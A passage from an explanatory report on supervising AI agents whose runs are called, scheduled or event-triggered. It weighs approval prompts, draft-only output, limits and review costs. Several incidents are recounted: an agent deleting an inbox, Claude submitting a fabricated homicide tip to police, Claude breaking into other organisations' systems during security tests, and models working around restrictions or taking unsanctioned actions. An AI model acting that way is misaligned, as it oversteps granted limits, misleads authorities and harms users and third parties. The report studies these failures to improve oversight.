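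Several of the ten concern who can use an agent and what it can reach. Makers share agents with the whole organisation, let people use them without signing in, or leave passwords in the agents' instructions. Some agents can email any address, so a planted instruction could make them send out internal data. Others run on their maker's credentials or keep tools that nobody has reviewed. The list also includes agents without proper instructions, because a hostile message can steer them more easily.

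Two items have more to do with neglect. Dormant agents, connections and actions have gone unused for a while. Microsoft's searches cover published agents with no activity for 30 days and old connections that still hold a maker's login. Orphaned agents belong to people who have left or whose accounts no longer work. Microsoft warns that both kinds may still have access to sensitive systems, and that a published agent can still be called even if everyone has forgotten it.

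Inactivity is an unreliable sign that an event-triggered agent has been neglected. An agent that waits for a product recall may do nothing for a year and still be worth keeping. A search for dormant agents will also miss an agent that writes a nightly report for a manager who has left. A search for owners with disabled accounts should find that agent if the manager owned it. If the owner is a colleague who still works there, neither search will find it.

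In Microsoft's opening example, someone on a support team builds a help desk agent, connects it to a company database and decides that users needn't sign in because only colleagues will use it. Microsoft says this simple agent already has more than half of the ten problems. None of them requires a schedule or an event, so the list fits the access view best. Such problems probably last longer in an agent that nobody calls, though, because no user is there to question why it has so much access.

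Microsoft says it sees these mistakes repeatedly but gives no counts. An organisation can run the searches on its own agents, and the results would be more useful to it than an industry average.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, wrote that an AI agent had deleted her entire inbox. Goldman reports that Yue was using OpenClaw, software for agents that run on a person's own computer, on a Mac mini. She had told the agent to ask for confirmation first, but she had to run to the machine to stop it. She called the episode a "rookie mistake".

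Goldman's article is about agents that work while people sleep, but Goldman doesn't report what started this run. Yue may have asked for it a minute earlier, or a schedule may have started it, so the case isn't evidence for or against the trigger view. Yue noticed while there was still something to stop, so this wasn't a long unattended failure.

The same workflow had worked for weeks in Yue's test inbox. In the real inbox, by Yue's account, the agent lost the original instruction. Goldman doesn't explain how, but Anadkat says in the same article that many agents' memory is "either nonexistent or fragile", which would fit. The safeguard was an instruction to ask first, so it stopped working when the agent forgot it. If Yue had given the agent permission to read email but not delete it, the agent couldn't have deleted any, even after forgetting the instruction.

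Weeks of successful tests were also weak evidence of how the agent would behave on the real inbox. TechWolf's advice to run a task by hand once before scheduling it is still good, but one run on ordinary data can't show what the agent will do with a much bigger or messier inbox.

Monitoring limited the damage at best, and that depended on Yue being close enough to run to the computer. If this had happened at three in the morning, she would presumably have woken up to an empty inbox. The trigger matters indirectly, because it affects whether anyone is around to stop the agent. A read-only connection would have protected the inbox at any hour.

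Bret Greenstein, a consultant Goldman interviewed, drew a similar distinction by task. Greenstein was comfortable with agents scanning messages or tracking news overnight, but unsure about having one answer customer feedback "while I'm sleeping", which is roughly what the shop's refund agent does.

### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was in a test that required it to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described a murder and had a form for tips, which Claude filled in.

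Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from signing in or registering anywhere, giving personal details, buying things or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms.

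The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the test, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. They called the delay, which they put at two months, unacceptable. The delay includes both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to report it. Better monitoring would shorten the first, but the second depends on people deciding to report what they find.

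Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups several such incidents into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the known cases minimal and attributes most of the cases to persistence, its term for Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping. The police tip doesn't fit that explanation very well, since nothing had blocked the form. The model seems to have done something its instructions didn't rule out, much as the shop's agent might pay a refund to a new bank account because the manager never mentioned bank accounts.

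This run was part of an automated test that Anthropic's staff had designed, and no incoming email or morning schedule is known to have started it. It still resembled the shop's seven o'clock run, because nobody chose the particular page that Claude worked on. A person picking pages for practice tasks would surely have skipped one about a real murder. This gives the trigger view some support, since a caller judging this page at the time would probably have prevented the tip.

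Limiting the model's access would have prevented this more reliably. Submitting a form is a write action, so a model that could only read pages couldn't have sent the tip, whatever page came up. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

### Finding an incident months later

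Records of what a model did don't help until somebody searches them for the right thing. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a longer delay. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material to share with METR, a group that evaluates AI models. In those transcripts they found a fourth incident, from January.

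Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. One person reading a transcript a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 70 years to read just the flagged ones, so only software could search the full set.

The scan was looking for break-ins, however, so it could easily miss other kinds of harm. Anthropic published the results on 9 September, and the police heard about the July tip four weeks later. It isn't clear whether the transcript with the tip was among the 481 million. If it was, the scan could have worked as intended and still not reported it, because a false tip is much less severe than breaking into someone's computers.

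A check that works during the run can avoid the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one for the company's own tests. It detects when a model tries aggressively to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This cuts the time to notice those actions from months to perhaps seconds. The check probably wouldn't have caught the police tip, though, because a test on random web pages needs internet access, so access was expected.

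For a business, the delay in noticing errors affects their cost as much as the error rate does. In the earlier invented example, wrong refunds from runs that emails start cost the shop 54 dollars a day. The shop loses about that much if it notices within a day. With the same skill and error rate, it loses 4,374 dollars if noticing takes 81 days, as long as the tip took to reach the police.

### What a failure rate would need

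These cases don't show how often unattended runs fail. Newspapers report a deleted inbox or a false murder tip because such failures are unusual, and nobody publishes how many inboxes agents sort correctly. The cases also don't show whether runs that people call fail less often, because the trigger is unknown in one case and the others happened in a company's own tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports both the number of failures and the number of runs, so a failure rate can be calculated. In a set of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. That is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The rate also applies only to a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual safeguards off, which is very different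 from answering complaints about furniture.

A failure rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic's four break-ins among 481 million transcripts come to about one in 120 million. The July search found three of the same four among 141,000, or one in 47,000. The second figure is probably more useful to a reader, because most of the 481 million transcripts gave Claude little opportunity to break into anything. A vendor could make an agent look very safe by including many low-risk runs in the count, such as daily news summaries.

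A useful comparison would keep the skill, model and access the same and change only how the run starts. The shop could randomly assign half of its complaints to employees who call the refund skill and let the other half start it by email. Someone would check the refunds against the policy, including those from runs marked as successful, and look for emails that should have started a run but didn't. They would also record when anyone first noticed each mistake and whether anyone was watching at the time. If 2% of the email runs and 1% of the called runs went wrong, the shop would need about 2,300 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At sixty complaints a day, that would take about eleven weeks.

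The vendors could do this much faster, since they already keep records of millions of runs and what started them. They would still need people to check a random sample of the results, because the records mostly show how a session ended. Microsoft could start with something easier by publishing how many agents each of its ten searches covers and how many it finds.

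## Designing human oversight for called, scheduled and event-triggered runs

The furniture shop has to decide how to supervise its refund agent before anyone has published a failure rate. Its staff can act at five points: when they set up the task, before a write action, while the agent works, when the output is ready but hasn't taken effect, and in a later review. Setup and later review are possible for every kind of run, but the other three points need either someone who is present or work that can wait until someone is.

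### Reviewing the task before it runs

An hour spent checking a task's instructions, connectors and trigger covers every later run. If emails start the task 144 times a day, that is less than a second of checking per run over a month. A called run gets some of this review each time, because the employee chooses what to ask for. A scheduled or event-triggered run reuses its original instructions, so a mistake repeats until somebody corrects it.

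*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* suggests that organisations decide whether to allow unattended runs and who must approve them. Enterprise customers can partly enforce that decision, because Anthropic has a separate permission for scheduled tasks that administrators can give to only some roles. An organisation could then let everyone call a skill but allow only a few people to schedule it.

The reviewer also needs to read the skill itself. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) searched 1.53 million English-language skills from public GitHub repositories for lines that loosen human oversight, such as an instruction to proceed without asking the user. They labelled about 2,100 passages by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. About 5.8% of the skills contained at least one such line. In the hand-labelled sample, 70.1% of these lines applied unconditionally.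 Most of the lines let a workflow run without interruption and aren't malicious.

In 1.5% of the lines, calling the skill counts as approval for what it does. That's reasonable when an employee calls it. But if an email starts the skill, the agent still reads that its actions are approved, even though nobody has approved them.

Software doesn't find these lines very well. The better of two open-source skill scanners caught 46% of them, and nearly three-quarters of its warnings were wrong. A language model using Sanko and Tian's own definitions caught 61%, with far fewer false alarms. For a skill that can pay people, it seems worth having a person read the whole file.

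A skill can easily cancel a safeguard that exists only as an instruction, but cancelling one that the software enforces is harder. For September, Microsoft (2026) planned a setting that makes a Copilot Studio agent pause before it uses a particular tool, "independent of the agent's instructions". The request to proceed appears in the channel where people use the agent, such as Teams. That suits a called run, but the shop would still need someone to watch the channel at night.

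An organisation can also put a person between the event and the run. In one of Anthropic's examples, a GitHub trigger fires only when a maintainer (someone who looks after the project) adds a certain label to a proposed change. If the shop's mail system allowed it, an employee could start refund runs the same way, by looking at each complaint and labelling the ones that need a refund. An event would still trigger the run, but an employee would already have judged that this complaint needs a refund today. The drawbacks are that the employee spends a few seconds on each email and no refunds start overnight.

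### Approval before a write action

OpenAI's workspace agents ask for approval before write actions by default, but for some apps the builder can switch to "Never ask" or choose which write actions need approval. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a similar choice for individual users, who can set an action to be always allowed, need approval or be blocked. For example, a user might let Claude read her calendar but require it to get her approval before sending each invitation.

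All three kinds of run can use approval prompts. In a called run, the employee can answer a prompt in a few seconds. In a scheduled or event-triggered run, answering takes the same few seconds, plus however many hours pass before somebody sees the prompt.

OpenAI's approval setting belongs to the agent, so it presumably applies however a run starts. A builder who tires of approving refunds at her desk and chooses "Never ask" would also remove the check from the overnight runs. She could avoid this by duplicating the agent, which OpenAI allows, and keeping stricter settings on the copy that starts by itself.

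Organisations also have to decide who gets the prompt. Microsoft's *Request information from humans in the loop* describes an action that pauses an automated workflow and emails a question to one or more named reviewers. The workflow uses the first response and ignores the rest. If three people are named, a refund won't be held up because one of them is on holiday, but the workflow will ignore a colleague who knows the customer if someone else replies first.

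### When nobody answers

Unanswered prompts in Anthropic's cloud tasks wait until someone responds. In Power Automate, according to Microsoft, a workflow can wait 28 days for an approval before it fails, but the request stays on the list of approvals until somebody deletes it. If the shop's manager came back from a month's holiday and approved an old refund, she might believe the customer had been refunded, when the workflow that would have paid the refund had already failed.

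Other products make the wait easier to notice, or avoid it. A program that starts an OpenAI workspace agent can check the run's status, and OpenAI's *Trigger workspace agent runs* lists "suspended" as the status of an agent waiting for an external action or tool. The shop's program could text someone if a run stayed suspended for an hour.

CloudRadial's *Handling Action Required items in the Inbox* says that an agent in the vendor's software can pause for information or approval when a person runs it interactively. When an automated workflow launches the agent, it pauses only for approval and finishes without the missing information. For example, a shop's agent launched this way would still wait for approval of a payment, but it would not ask which of two tables a customer meant.

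An automated check can also fail to return a decision in time. In Copilot Studio, an outside security service can check each tool before the agent uses it, though Microsoft still labels this feature a preview. If no decision arrives within one second, the agent goes ahead by default, but administrators can choose to block it instead. Going ahead may suit a chat in which a customer is waiting, but blocking seems better for an overnight agent that pays refunds.

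Whoever sets up an approval step should also set a time limit, name a second approver and decide what happens if neither answers. For a refund, the obvious choice is to withhold payment and leave the complaint for the support desk. The choice is less obvious for an agent that responds to website failures, because waiting for an answer could do more damage than a clumsy repair. After a long wait, a refund agent should reread the order record before it pays, because an employee may have refunded the customer by phone in the meantime.

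### Draft-only output

Having the agent produce a draft avoids most of these problems because the run can finish without waiting for someone to respond. In an example from Anthropic, a monitoring tool reports a surge of errors and starts a Claude Code task. Claude investigates, writes a possible fix and opens a draft pull request, which the on-call engineer reviews. OpenAI describes a sales agent that runs at eight every weekday and drafts recommendations but does not contact customers without approval.

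This works for called, scheduled and event-triggered runs. It adds reading time and delay, and it requires a system that separates proposing a change from making it. GitHub separates the two well, but a payment service may not. The shop could have the agent write proposed refunds into a table, and have a simple program pay only those that an employee has ticked. The agent then wouldn't need access to the payment service at all.

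One agent's draft could still start a second agent. Anthropic's documentation includes another task that starts whenever somebody opens a pull request, and Anthropic offers a filter that skips drafts. The shop would need a similar precaution if another of its agents watched the refund table for new rows.

### Watching, stopping and reviewing runs

When a program starts a Claude Code cloud task, it gets a link where a person can watch the run and step in by continuing the conversation. The shop could post each link in its support channel. Watching works best for called runs and for scheduled runs that start when staff are in. The watcher has to follow the whole run, which is hard to justify for a refund that takes a minute.

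Stopping future runs is easier than catching one in progress, but someone still has to be available to do it. A Claude Code task has an on/off switch that pauses its schedule. The task belongs to one person's account, so if that person is away, a colleague may have to ask the organisation's account owner, whose switch turns off everyone's scheduled tasks. OpenAI lets administrators unpublish or delete a single workspace agent.

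People can review any run afterwards without having been present for it. OpenAI's compliance tools give Enterprise customers a trace of every run and a log of every change to an agent. In Claude Code, an owner can ask why last night's run did nothing, and Claude reads the run's log and explains. Review can prevent only later mistakes, and it is less useful the longer a mistake goes unnoticed.

### Limits that need no reviewer

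Some controls work even when no person is present during a run. A builder can use ordinary language to describe a limit on a workspace agent's actions, such as which document it may read. OpenAI's software turns the description into a rule, which the builder checks before saving. Administrators can also limit action parameters for the whole workspace, so that limits apply even if an individual builder forgets to set them.

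These limits apply to the agent's requests to an app, not to what the app returns. OpenAI's example is a rule that stops an agent from searching email for the word "confidential". A search that the rule allows could still return an email containing that word.

Caps on the number of runs limit how much can go wrong before anyone notices. Claude Code rejects custom schedules that run more than once an hour, and it drops GitHub events above a cap. If the shop's agent dropped emails the same way, some customers would get no reply, so the shop would do better to queue the extra emails. Spending caps also help, though as of April OpenAI offered them for workspaces and roles, not for single agents.

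Administrators can also block the triggers that start runs automatically, but this has side effects. According to Microsoft, existing agents that break a new policy can fail when someone publishes or runs them. In Copilot Studio, the connector that administrators block to stop event triggers also controls automated evaluations that use a signed-in account, so blocking it can stop builders from testing their agents this way. Microsoft lets a policy exclude chosen environments, so an organisation could allow event triggers only in one environment where it reviews each agent first.

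These measures are of little use for an agent that nobody knows about, so it helps to keep a list. OpenAI's admin console shows which workspace agents exist and how people use them. An organisation would want to add details that a console can't supply, such as who answers the agent's prompts and who may switch it off at night. Each entry also needs a named owner who still works there. Keeping the list takes perhaps a few minutes per agent each month, and it covers agents that people call as well as those that schedules or events start.

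### Approving 432 actions a day

An example with invented numbers shows how much time approval can take. Suppose the shop gets 144 complaints a day, one every ten minutes, and for each one the agent edits the order record, issues a refund and sends a reply. If a person has to approve all three write actions, that makes 432 prompts a day, which take 2.4 hours at 20 seconds each.

Suppose also that one refund in a hundred is wrong. Of the 144 refunds, 130 are for 100 dollars or less and average 60 dollars, while the other 14 average 400. With no checks, the shop would lose about 134 dollars a day, 78 on small refunds and 56 on large ones.

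An employee who has to approve every action would see a wrong refund about once in 300 prompts. If she refused wrong refunds at the same low rate as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, she would save the shop 18 dollars a day. If she blocked about 60% of them, as Yan's participants did with overreach, she would save 80 dollars a day. She would also miss mistakes that don't look like mistakes in a prompt, such as a polite email refusing a customer who was owed a refund.

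The shop could instead show her each complaint once, with the refund, the record and the reply together. She would then make 144 decisions, which would take 1.3 hours at 33 seconds each, the median time for the most informative display that Hossain and colleagues tested.

Or she could review only refunds above 100 dollars. Microsoft's training exercise *Expense Claims Agent with Approvals (Human-in-the-Loop)* uses the same idea for managers who want to review only what needs human judgement. She would get 14 prompts a day and could spend two minutes on each, or 28 minutes in total. If the extra care let her stop 60% of the wrong refunds among them, she would save 34 dollars a day, nearly twice what she saves by clicking through everything at the testers' rate. She would also see the café's request for 2,400 dollars. But she would miss all 78 dollars of wrong small refunds, any bad reply or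 edit that came with them, and requests from customers who have learned to stay below the limit by asking for 99 dollars.

The third arrangement is to let every refund go ahead and have her check 15 of them the next morning, which takes half an hour at two minutes each. This prevents none of the previous day's losses. If one refund in a hundred is wrong, the sample will include a wrong one on only about 14% of days. The check is much better at finding a change that affects many refunds. If somebody edited the skill and one refund in five started going wrong, the next morning's sample would include a wrong one about 96% of the time. She should pick the sample from the inbox instead of the list of runs, because the list leaves out emails that never started a run.

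Combining the threshold with the sample would take the shop about an hour a day, less than half the time that approving everything takes. The shop would still need to cap the number of runs in case someone flooded the inbox overnight. Even with a cap of 12 runs an hour, the agent could make 108 refunds between midnight and nine. At up to 100 dollars each, these could total 10,800 dollars, so the shop would probably want to limit the total amount refunded as well.

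### A fixed rule or the ability to intervene

An organisation could avoid these calculations with a fixed rule that a person must approve every write action before an event-triggered agent takes it. Copilot Cowork comes close to this by default, as it drafts and waits when a task starts from an email or meeting. The rule is easy to write down and audit, and it covers the runs that strangers can start.

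Earlier advice on approval was narrower. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* treats requiring approval and being able to interrupt an agent as separate practices. According to Sanko and Tian, it recommends human approval for consequential or irreversible actions. Approval would then depend on what the agent does, so a large refund at noon would need it, but labelling a support ticket at night would not.

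Anthropic argues that people can oversee an agent well without approving each step, as long as they can intervene when it matters. It wants regulators to look at whether people can do this, without prescribing how.

Supporters of the fixed rule would have to show that people who get hundreds of approval prompts a day stop enough bad actions to justify the time, and that approval adds something beyond limits on amounts and recipients. The evidence on approval fatigue makes the first point hard to show. They would also have to explain why the rule doesn't require approval for a batch of forty refunds that an employee starts.

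Anthropic has to show that somebody can intervene when a run starts at three in the morning, but its evidence comes mostly from people who supervise coding agents from their screens. It points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. It estimated that 73% of actions by agents built on its models had a human in the loop in some way, but it expects its figures for human involvement to be too high.

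The two positions differ less than they seem to on actions that nobody can undo. If the payment service lets the shop cancel a refund for an hour, an alert that wakes the manager within five minutes puts her in a position to intervene. If the money leaves at once, she can intervene only beforehand, by approving the refund or setting a limit that blocks it. For actions that are easy to undo, Anthropic has the better case, provided the organisation tests whether intervention works. The shop could plant a harmless but obviously wrong order edit one night and time how long somebody takes to notice and reverse it.

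Some companies already decide whether a person must approve an action based on what the action does. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes Anthropic customers who let an automated check handle most approvals. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set the check not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto checks each step by hand when working on live infrastructure. Before the automated check existed, Kai Zhou at Nuro built a prototype that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. At the shop, sending one action in ten to a person would mean about 43 prompts a day instead of 432. Anthropic chose these stories to promote its product, so they show that the arrangement can work but not how often it does.

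### Matching oversight to the run and the action

When an agent only reads or drafts, a called run needs little oversight beyond the employee who asked for the result and will read it. A scheduled run needs someone who expects the draft at a certain time and will notice if it doesn't arrive. With event-triggered runs, nobody knows how many drafts to expect, so the organisation should cap the number of runs and occasionally compare the drafts with the inbox.

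Some write actions are easy to undo, such as editing an order record that keeps its old values. The employee who calls the skill can check the result and reverse it, so a prompt before each edit would add little. For a scheduled run, a named person can check a sample soon after it finishes, ideally during working hours. Event-triggered edits can build up overnight, so they need automatic limits, a daily check of a sample, and a pause switch that someone on call can use.

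Refunds and sent emails are hard to undo. In a called run, the employee can approve each case with the complaint in front of her, if she handles them one at a time. If she starts a batch and leaves, the shop should treat it as a scheduled run. A scheduled run can hold its payments for a named person to approve in the morning, since a few hours' delay rarely matters to a customer who wrote the day before. For event-triggered runs, the shop can require approval for payments above a threshold and enforce limits on the amount and recipient of smaller ones, accepting some small losses. If it can't enforce those limits, it should hold every payment for approval.

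| Kind of run | Only reads or drafts | Write actions that are easy to undo | Write actions that are hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called | The caller reads the result | The caller checks and reverses mistakes | The caller approves each case |
| Scheduled | A named reader expects the draft at a set time | A named person checks a sample soon after the run | Payments and messages wait for a named approver |
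| Event-triggered | Cap on runs; occasional comparison with the inbox | Limits, caps, a daily sample and an on-call pause switch | Approval above a threshold and enforced limits below it; otherwise hold everything |
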